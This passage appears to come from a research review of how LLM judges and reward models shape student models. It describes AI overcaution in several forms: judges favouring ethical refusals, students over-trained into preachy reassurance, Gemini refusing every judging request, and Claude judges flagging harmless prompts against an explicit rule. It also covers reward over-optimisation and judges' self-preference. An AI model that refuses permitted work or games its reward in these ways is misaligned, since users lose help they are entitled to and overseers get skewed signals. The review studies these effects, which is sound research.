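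A judge that objects to the advice itself, as Haiku did, rewards cautious conduct, so adding a warning probably wouldn't change its verdict. Command A might approve the advice if it came with a warning. A student trained on Haiku's verdicts could learn to decline financial questions, while one trained on Command A's could learn to answer them with a disclaimer. This is only a possibility, because the judges rated each response separately and never compared an answer with a warning to one without.

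### Expressions of uncertainty

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" expresses caution about whether an answer is true, not whether it could do harm. Linguists call such phrases epistemic markers. These include weakeners, such as "I'm not sure", which express doubt, and strengtheners, such as "certainly", which express confidence.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests how judges react to phrases that express confidence or doubt. In its question-answering part, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and decides whether the response is correct. GPT-4o added these phrases to 2,000 responses without changing the answers, so the verdicts should stay the same. People checked that the edited responses sounded natural.

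Hedges often made judges less likely to accept correct answers. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but only 73.7% when they contained a hedge (a "weakener"). Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while Llama 3 70B's fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. Expressions of confidence ("strengtheners") had much smaller effects, usually negative, so the judges weren't simply rewarding confidence.

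In the benchmark's 823 instruction-following comparisons, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response. Here GPT-4 Turbo penalised hedges too. When only the correct response contained a hedge, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3%. GPT-4o's fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing.

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apology test, GPT-4o strongly favoured the opening "I cannot respond to this" when choosing the safer response. In EMBER, it penalised hedged openings when checking whether an answer was correct. One of EMBER's weakeners, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", closely resembles the apology test's opening. The two studies used different prompts as well as different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it counts against the idea that GPT-4o generally prefers cautious wording.

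As a judge, Llama 3 70B penalised hedging much more than it rewarded apologies. Adding apologies raised a model's win rate by 6 points. In a separate experiment, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* used the same judge to compare GPT-4o's responses with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons without hedging and 22.8% when its responses contained hedges. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that drop is equivalent to a loss of about 1.6 in reward.

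The penalty also appears outside factual questions. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models grade hedged and confident versions of answers to job-interview questions. The two versions had equivalent content, and the researchers chose hedges meant to sound like a manner of speaking rather than a lack of knowledge. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and the confident ones 3.28, and all seven models scored the hedged versions lower.

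### Hedges in reward models and human labels

Reward models also penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

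None of the five reward models followed this order reliably. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four recent models and 9.4 for an older one, which was less accurate to begin with. One of the recent models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark, it preferred a hedged correct answer to a blunt wrong one only 46% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one 2.4% of the time, even though doubt is most appropriate there. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a related bias by attaching confidence scores to otherwise identical responses. Reward models favoured the version with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad.

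This dislike of hedges may come from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four preference datasets behind an early reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts with hedges won 9% less often than plain texts. The reward model's scores differed much more, averaging 4.03 for plain openings such as "The answer is", 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Training may have turned a mild human preference into a strong one, though scoring openings with no answer attached is an artificial test.

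EMBER's human judges, by contrast, were almost indifferent to hedges, correctly assessing 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. The difference in tasks explains much of the disagreement. EMBER gave its annotators a reference answer and asked only whether the response was correct, while preference annotators had to say which text they liked better and often had no reference. Human raters are also less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews this literature. So a judge that penalises hedges is harsher than people checking facts, but may not be harsher than people stating preferences.

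A student model that learns to drop its hedges becomes less useful to people who rely on them to decide when to check an answer. Participants in *Relying on the Unreliable* trusted a response that expressed neither doubt nor certainty nearly 90% of the time, about as often as one that claimed to be certain. When the response was hedged, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves.

More recent judges seem to handle hedges better, at least on factual questions. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made the test hard by hedging the correct answer and wording the wrong one assertively. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose correctly 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The researchers didn't report accuracy on the same pairs without the altered wording, but even if it was 100%, the wording lowered Opus's accuracy by only 1 point and the other two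 judges' by less than 8.

Warning the judge about assertive phrasing raised Gemma's accuracy to 96.4% and gpt-oss's to 96.0%, so the wording caused some of the remaining errors. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark from 2022, and a judge that can already answer them has little need to rely on tone. The penalty could be larger on questions the judge can't check.

### Refusals, apologies, warnings and hedges compared

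The evidence that judges favour caution more than people do is strongest for ethical refusals, where Pasch compared judges and people on the same pairs. In experiments, apologies strongly swayed judges from 2024, but only when the judges had to choose the safer response, and there was no human comparison. In the Arena data, judges were no more lenient than people towards moral warnings, but nobody has run a controlled test. Judges have mostly penalised expressions of uncertainty, although the strongest recent judge tested barely did so.

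The first premise of the inheritance claim therefore holds for a narrower trait than "caution". If students do absorb their judges' preferences, they will probably refuse somewhat more often on ethical grounds and admit doubt less often.

This affects how researchers should measure the student. If ethical refusals rose while hedges disappeared, a single score for caution could stay flat, and the experiment would look like a null result. Counting apologies as refusals would make a student appear safer when it had only learned to say "I cannot respond to this" before answering in full.

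## Whether judges prefer responses that resemble their own

Models that serve as judges also write refusals when they receive harmful requests. A judge that rates refusals generously may therefore be favouring text that resembles its own rather than caution in general, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Self-preference would reward a student model for refusing the way the judge does, while a general preference for caution would reward refusals however they are worded.

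### What counts as self-preference

A judge that picks its own response isn't necessarily biased, because that response may be the better one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore measure the bias on cases where the judge's response is worse. They show the judge its own inferior response next to a better one from a reference model, then replace the judge's response with an equally inferior one from another model. The bias is the difference

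s(own, reference) − s(other, reference),

where s(A, B) is the probability that the judge picks A over B. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answers 45% of the time and other models' wrong answers 40% of the time. Its self-preference is then 5 percentage points, and the remaining 40 points are ordinary bad judging.

Four things can lead a judge to pick its own response:

- the response is better, so any competent judge would pick it
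- the judge recognises the response as its own and favours it for that reason
- the wording is more probable under the judge, which rates predictable text highly whoever wrote it
- the judge applies the same values when it writes and when it rates, as when a model trained to put warnings in medical answers also rewards them

A judge is not biased if it prefers its own response because that response is better. Recognition, familiarity and shared values are hard to tell apart as causes of the preference, since a model usually assigns high probability to its own text, which also reflects its values. Shared beliefs could have the same effect. A commenter on the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* pointed out that a judge marking an answer implicitly answers the question itself. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the judge will often mark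 its copy correct even if it doesn't recognise the writing.

### Controlling for quality

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in another 2024 paper, attributed self-preference to familiarity instead. This account of both papers follows the summary in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

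Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with their stricter comparison. They argue that a judge is bad at assessing answers to questions it can't answer itself, so it may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods measured. The effect reversed on the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo picked their own inferior summaries about half the time but picked other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

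The 89.6% figure is less decisive than it sounds, because a judge that guessed at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time. The original measure counts all of those picks as self-preference, so any sensible baseline would remove most of them. The absolute size of the remaining effect is more informative. On MMLU's exam-style questions, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the comparison. The effect disappeared for most judges on maths problems. It persisted more often in tasks such as following instructions and translating, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

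Another way to control for quality is to keep the responses fixed and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared the same responses to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge rated its own text, so the study measured a preference for responses from the judge's family.

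Each judge supported its own family's responses more than the other three judges did on average, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Qwen's responses, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not shrink the effect. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would be misleading. It would show a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest.

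The pattern also appears outside general chat. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated customer complaints and found that each of four judges gave its largest advantage to its own model family. This advantage was smallest for GPT-5.

### Twenty judges on equally good responses

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested more judges than the other studies and found that many of them preferred other models' responses to their own. Twenty models each answered 100 instructions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers to the same instruction counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by soaking it in a bag of vinegar. Claude's answer included a short caveat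 about protecting the finish.

Each model then judged pairs that contained its own answer. It saw every pair in both orders, and a pick counted only if the model chose the same answer both times. The bias score is

β = (how often the judge picks its own answer) − (how often it picks a designated answer when both come from other models).

Of the 20 models tested as judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers and three had scores close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Seven of the 20 were poor judges that often failed to identify the better answer even when the difference was large. Among the other 13, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three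 showed little bias either way.

"Equally good" is approximate. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than the 0.25-point threshold separating equal answers from unequal ones. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification in 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample.

The baseline also fails to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, as Yang and colleagues intend it to. The definition includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one, so the baseline comes to about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes. A judge that likes caveats and also writes them would still get a positive score, even if it were indifferent to authorship. β therefore combines the effects of recognition, familiarity and shared values, and it can't show which of them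 is at work in LongCat-Flash-Chat.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The study's two other measures of self-preference disagreed with this one and with each other, so whether a particular judge favours itself depends partly on how researchers measure it.

### Removing style and adding labels

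Chae and colleagues removed writing style by having judges rate choices instead of prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated the task 30 times. All the wording came from the list, but the choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

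Seven judges gave higher average scores to their own selections than to other judges' selections. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points, but it fell to 0.00 without two judges that barely varied their scores. The average effect was also not significant in a model that included all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them.

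Judges varied considerably in that second model, so an average near zero doesn't mean each judge was neutral. Some may favour their own responses while others disfavour them, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. The experiment is also weak evidence about refusals, because it removed differences in wording, which a preference for familiar refusals would depend on.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. For each judge, the researchers matched selections that it had rated about equally when it saw no labels. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude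 Opus 4.7 only raised scores and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

The label also affected ratings of full research proposals, raising overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and lowering feasibility scores by 0.12. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a similar effect, in which models changed their verdicts on identical text when told who had supposedly written it.

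Judges can therefore favour work they believe is their own. In ordinary AI feedback, though, the prompt doesn't identify the author of either response. This preference would matter if a pipeline asked a model to compare its own earlier draft with someone else's, or if the judge could infer authorship from style. Chae and colleagues did not test whether style alone can trigger the preference.

### Familiar wording and preference leakage

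Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity by recording how probable each response was under each judge. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable per token as text from other families. When the researchers added this measure to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. This is a correlation, and text may be probable under a judge for the same reasons that the judge prefers it. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning explained none of the effect, but it was too coarse to detect features such as hedging.

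A judge can also find a model's responses familiar because of the data that model was trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied student models trained to imitate a stronger model's written responses. They define preference leakage as a judge overrating such a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between the resulting students. Let W(i, j) be the share of contests that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge. The preference leakage score for models i and j is

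½ · [(W(i, i) − A_i)/A_i + (W(j, j) − A_j)/A_j],

where A_i is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and A_j is the average of W(j, j) and W(j, i). If two students are equally good overall, and each wins 62% of contests before its related judge and 38% before the other judge, the score is 24%.

The averages below come from two benchmarks. The student was Mistral-7B, and the judges and training data came from GPT and Gemini models.

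| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text, using the same instructions | 19.3% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text, using different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

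Judges were therefore still biased after their text had passed through an intermediate model, but having the same developer made little difference when the models came from different generations.

These scores depend heavily on which two models the researchers compared. The score was −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but 16.4% for Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5. If a judge's win rates for the two students add up to 100%, both halves of the formula measure how far the two judges disagree, so the score can't show which judge is biased. Gemini may have been the only judge that strongly favored its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

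The leakage probably doesn't depend on judges recognizing their own students' responses. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those responses, their accuracy was close to chance or below it. The responses did carry traces of their origin, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting responses to remove their distinctive style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%, so the judges were apparently responding to features whose source they couldn't identify.

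Imitating a judge's text exposes a student to far more of the judge's style than learning from the judge's labels does. The score fell to 5.2% when the judges only chose between pairs of the student's own responses and the student learned from those choices through DPO.

### Values and character

Judges may also favour a response because it meets the standards they were trained to follow. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), language models trained to have different characters rated the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character. Judges from the same model family as the author were no better at recognising its character. Character training seems to have changed a judge's standards for all stories more than it made the judge favour similar authors.

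Agreement has a much larger effect when the text states a position outright. The UIUC Conversational AI Lab asked 15 models to rate how persuasive claims were. A bare assertion that matched a model's training scored up to 3.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than an opposing claim with the same structure. The models favored matching claims even when told to consider only the rhetoric. Fine-tuning a model on a fictional character shifted its ratings by as much as 6 points, which is evidence that training contributes to the effect.

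Refusals are more like those claims than like Garg's stories, because an ethical refusal states a view about what a model ought to do, while a story may show little of its author's character. A judge trained to hold that view may find the refusal convincing however it is worded, but neither study included refusals.

### Testing whether judges favour their own refusals or any refusal

If self-preference explains the leniency that Pasch found, a judge should favour refusals phrased like its own, whereas a general preference for safety should lead it to favour refusals by any author. The table gives invented figures for how often a refusal would beat a direct answer to the same request under each explanation. Models A and B both refuse such requests.

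| Rater | Self-preference: A's refusal | Self-preference: B's refusal | General value: A's refusal | General value: B's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| People | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Using judges from two model families, as Al Hasan and Biswas did, could offset each judge's preference for its own wording, but not a value that both judges learned in safety training.

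To run the test, researchers could collect refusals of the same requests from several models and pit each one against the same direct answer. Every model would judge every refusal, and so would people. The formula that Awuni and colleagues use to separate quality from family preference would fit this design:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

P(j, c) is how often judge j picks a refusal written by model c, and μ is the overall average. The term a_j is judge j's leniency towards all refusals, b_c is the general appeal of model c's refusals, and γ_jc is judge j's extra preference for refusals by model c. If judges valued safety in general, P(j, c) would be higher than the rate at which people pick refusals, whichever model wrote them. If judges preferred their own refusals, γ_jc would be positive where the judge and the author are the same model. In Awuni and colleagues' own experiment, a_j had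 to be zero because each judge divided a fixed amount of support among the four families.

The direct answers should come from a model unrelated to any judge. Otherwise a judge's preference for its own answers could hide its preference for its own refusals. Familiarity is harder to control for, because safety-tuned models often refuse in similar stock phrases, which may be highly probable under all of them. A judge that merely favours predictable text could therefore appear to prefer safe responses in general. The researchers would need to include some unusually worded refusals and measure how probable each refusal is under each judge.

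Researchers should also ask each judge to respond to the requests itself, because self-preference favours a refusal only if the judge would have refused too. If the judge would have answered a harmless question, a direct answer resembles its own response, so self-preference should make it less lenient towards refusals.

Existing results suggest a general preference more than self-preference, though none of them tests this properly. Most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges favoured the same apology, which none of them had written. The size of the gap in Pasch's data is also evidence that self-preference isn't the whole explanation. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won 24 percentage points more often with GPT-4o than with users, while the largest family preference that Awuni and colleagues found was 8.4 points. However, these figures come from different models and tasks, and judges may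 have stronger preferences about formulaic text such as refusals. Familiarity alone also doesn't easily explain why Pasch's judges were lenient mainly towards ethical refusals, since chatbots write technical refusals too.

A search found no study that had run the full test. The nearest result, from *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), concerns classification. Some judges counted nearly all of their own family's responses to harmful requests as refusals, including responses that ChatGPT-5 did not count as refusals. A judge that makes this mistake could reward a harmful answer from its own family as if it were a refusal, so people should decide which responses count as refusals before the judges compare them.

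## Whether the judge's safety training is the cause

A student can become over-cautious even when its judge has had no safety training. This happened in Constitutional AI, the experiment in which Bai and colleagues introduced AI feedback. It is the best evidence against the second premise of the inheritance claim, that the judge's own safety training causes the student's over-caution.

### Labels from judges without safety training

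Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. They gave a helpful-only model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones, to produce the student's starting point.

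The student then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, and a pretrained model with no further tuning compared them. This judge read a few worked examples, the conversation, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the responses marked (A) and (B). The researchers turned the judge's probabilities for the two options into soft labels, such as 0.75 to 0.25. They fitted a reward model to these labels and to 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the student.

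Soft labels worked much better than hard labels, which record only the winner. The researchers attribute this to the judge's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, so a 75% verdict was right about 75% of the time. Another reason is that hard labels push the reward model's scores for the two responses further apart for as long as training continues. For a pair with label p, the loss is smallest when the preferred response's score is higher by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 for a label of 0.75. A hard label sets p to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

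In a second version, the judge was a helpful-only model that reasoned in writing before it chose. It usually named a winner at the end of its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Students trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

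Clamping to 40–60% keeps the judge's choice but discards most of its confidence, since verdicts of 99% and 61% both become 60%. The table shows the effect on a student that can give only a cautious or a direct response and starts out equally likely to give either. As before, τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Label for the cautious response | Reward lead | Cautious responses after ideal training, τ = 0.5 | Cautious responses after ideal training, τ = 0.1 |
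|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 98% |

Clamping the labels makes a large difference when the penalty is strong, but with a weak penalty the student still ends up almost always cautious.

Students that trained for too long became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one student rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. The researchers then rewrote some of the principles. Under three of the 16 published principles, the judge should avoid responses that sound preachy, over-reactive, accusatory or condescending. The students' behaviour seemed to improve, though the researchers describe this only as a qualitative impression.

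A student can therefore become over-cautious even if its judge has had no safety training. The result doesn't show why judges are lenient towards refusals, because the students almost never refused evasively. Their faults were harshness and needless reassurance, whereas Pasch found that judges and users differed over ethical refusals. The students had also learned from the rewritten answers before any judge compared their responses, so some of their caution may come from that earlier training.

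### What instructions can do without safety training

The rewriting stage is evidence that instructions can make a helpful-only model over-cautious. Bai and colleagues found that the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model's first rewrite condemned theft and suggested food banks. After two more rounds, the model criticised its answer because the discussion of illegality might be too intense for young children. The user had not mentioned children, but one of the model's principles was to consider whether the response was suitable for them.

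Instructions may have had the same effect through human labellers. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels alone, answered "Why are prisons full of Black and Brown people?" with "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". The researchers suspect that their instruction to choose the more harmless response caused this, but they say another possible cause is that workers had to pick the more harmful response at each step of a conversation. They did not collect the labels again under different instructions to test either explanation.

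### Five possible causes

At least five things could make a judge's labels, or the student trained on them, more cautious than people would like. They can operate together, but we would expect different results from each.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Written principles | Rewording the principles changes the labels, even if the judge stays the same. |
| Over-optimisation | The student's caution grows the longer it trains against a fixed reward model, including one fitted to human labels. |
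| Pretraining data | The base model already favours caution, and judges built on different base models differ even after identical tuning. |
| Third-party role | People who rate responses to someone else's request are as lenient towards refusals as the judge is. |
| Safety training | A safety-tuned judge is more lenient towards refusals than a helpful-only version of the same model under the same instructions. |

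Over-optimisation means training so hard against a reward model that higher scores stop corresponding to better responses. If a reassuring phrase earns slightly more reward on most sensitive prompts, training can teach the student to add it to all of them. This fits the boilerplate in the over-trained students. Over-optimisation may also have affected assistants trained on human labels, whose harmlessness ratings fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect those assistants were becoming more evasive, and workers had by then been told to mark down evasive responses. In both cases, though, over-optimisation would only have exaggerated something the labels already rewarded, so it can't explain where the preference came from.

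Pasch asked the judges for the better answer without giving them a list of safety principles, and did not train a student. Written principles and over-optimisation of a student therefore cannot explain the gap Pasch found. The remaining possible explanations are pretraining, the judge's third-party role and safety training.

Pasch favours safety training as the explanation for judges' leniency towards ethical refusals, and proposes a mechanism called "alignment signaling", in which a model trained to follow safety guidelines treats another model's refusal as a sign of responsible behaviour. Pasch therefore predicted that judges would be more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but made no clear prediction about technical ones. The results fit this prediction, but they don't show that safety training is the cause, because both judges were safety-tuned and the study included no untuned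 model for comparison.

The judges may favour ethical refusals because they are third parties who don't need the answer, rather than because of their safety training. Not needing the answer should make a rater more tolerant of technical refusals too, and the judges were barely more tolerant of those, which seems to count against this explanation. But a rater who doesn't need the answer may think more about the harm it could do to others, which would favour ethical refusals in particular. Only a comparison with people rating strangers' requests could separate the two explanations.

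The evidence for pretraining as the cause comes from reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, researchers scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, then used word lists from psychology to identify the values that the highest-scoring tokens expressed. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed systematically in these values. The researchers then treated the differences between the two base models' word probabilities as rewards and found the same pattern before any preference training.

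These tests measured values expressed in single words, so they don't show that base models favour refusals. But recent base models may well have learned something about refusals from the chatbot conversations now on the web. A pretrained judge from 2026 is therefore a less reliable example of a model without safety training than the one in Constitutional AI.

Garg's experiment with trained characters showed that training after pretraining can also change a judge's standards for stories. Safety training could plausibly change a judge's standards for refusals too, but the experiment did not test this.

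### How far instructions override a judge's standards

If safety training gives a judge a fixed standard of safety, a new written policy should have little effect on its verdicts. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Annotators had recorded each prompt's topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy.

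The researchers first removed the policy, which changed accuracy by at most about 0.02. The judges evidently already had a standard similar to the written one. They then tested two altered policies. One classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified even neutral information on a sensitive topic, such as where to find resources on self-harm, as unsafe. Following these policies would have required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5% on average.

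Most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with their usual standard. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, they classified a set of texts about sports and other subjects with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then had the judges apply the same rule to the multilingual prompts, some of which were truly harmful. None of these prompts mentioned sports, so all of them counted as safe under the rule. Most judges still followed it, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, wrongly called 15% to 45% of the prompts unsafe. These errors are the study's clearest sign that some judges remain cautious even when instructed otherwise.

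The other results show rigidity more than caution. Judges that did not adjust to the stricter policy labelled too many prompts safe, so the same rigidity made them look permissive. Judges also varied in how rigid they were, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most responsive to a new policy and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least.

Alloula and colleagues attribute this rigidity to safety training, and their experiment with the task's wording provides some support. When they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2 and removed every reference to safety, judges responded to the altered policies more than twice as strongly. Under the self-harm and sexual content policy, accuracy on the prompts rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But the new wording lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges rated responses under the stricter policy.

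Two judges with extra safety training, Llama Guard and Nemotron Safety Guard, also did poorly on the sports rule. However, their developers had trained them specifically for a single classification task, which could make a model inflexible whatever the task was. The strong associations of the word "unsafe" could also come from pretraining.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Bai and colleagues, who thought that rewording the principles helped. The results may differ because their judges had no safety training and so had weaker standards of their own to override. That would support the view that safety training makes judges rigid, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

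### One rule at a time or all at once

A judge's verdict can also change while the judge and the wording of the rule stay the same. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) used simplified versions of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether the responses in 500 conversations broke these rules. Each judge saw the rules both one at a time and all together.

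The researchers coded a violation as 1, an unsure verdict as ½ and no violation as 0. A judge is consistent if

verdict on the whole set = the highest of its verdicts on the separate rules,

because breaking any one rule means breaking the set. With two rules, judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57, the figure was 40% to 80%.

In one conversation, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the assistant said yes. When GPT-OSS-120B was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it labelled the reply a violation. When it was given all 57 rules together, it described the reply as encouraging safe behaviour. Liao and colleagues show this example on the project's website.

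Some of the growth in inconsistency comes simply from having more rules to check. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when it checks a single rule. Across 57 separate checks, it has a 44% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. This effect can't explain changes in the verdicts on individual rules, but those changed too. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates when checked separately than when checked as a full set. For nearly all of these rules, the judge reported fewer violations when it saw the full set. There are no correct answers to compare with, so the full-set verdicts may be too lax or the separate verdicts too strict.

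"Lenient" here means finding fewer violations, which doesn't necessarily make a judge less cautious. Judges enforce a rule against giving regulated advice less strictly when it appears in a long list, but they could also enforce a rule against preaching less strictly. All six judges found fewer violations of the rule on expressing uncertainty when they saw the full set of rules. A student model trained on those verdicts might have less incentive to express uncertainty.

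In Constitutional AI, the judge saw one randomly chosen principle for each comparison. Showing it all 16 at once might have produced different labels, and a developer could easily attribute the change to the judge's training. Liao and colleagues did not train students on either kind of verdict, so the effect on a student is unknown. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Additional training reduced the inconsistency of one judge, Gemma 4 31B, from 71% to 38%.

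### Judges that decline to judge

Some judges give no verdict at all on sensitive material. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 100 sensitive statements from Gemini and ChatGPT, through both their websites and their APIs, so that AI judges could decide which version of each answer was more heavily moderated. Gemini 2.5 Flash was meant to be one of the judges, but it blocked every request to judge moderation, citing safety. The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

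Alloula and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a judge. Content filtering left more than 10% of the items in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests and model responses, without a usable verdict. The study's limit on errors was 2%, so the researchers excluded the judge from some experiments. A provider's filter can be separate from the model. If it is, switching to a helpful-only model behind the same filter would not recover the missing verdicts.

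Missing verdicts matter most when they are concentrated in the most sensitive requests. In an invented example, a dataset contains 100 sensitive pairs, each with a refusal and a direct answer. The judge would choose the refusal in 48 of the 60 most sensitive pairs and in 10 of the other 40, but it declines to judge the 60 most sensitive.

| What the developer does with the 60 missing verdicts | Share of the labels that favour the refusal |
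|---|---|
| Nothing is missing, because the judge answers every time | 58% |
| Drops the pairs | 25% |
| Records them as ties, each worth half a vote | 40% |
| Counts each block as a vote for the refusal | 70% |

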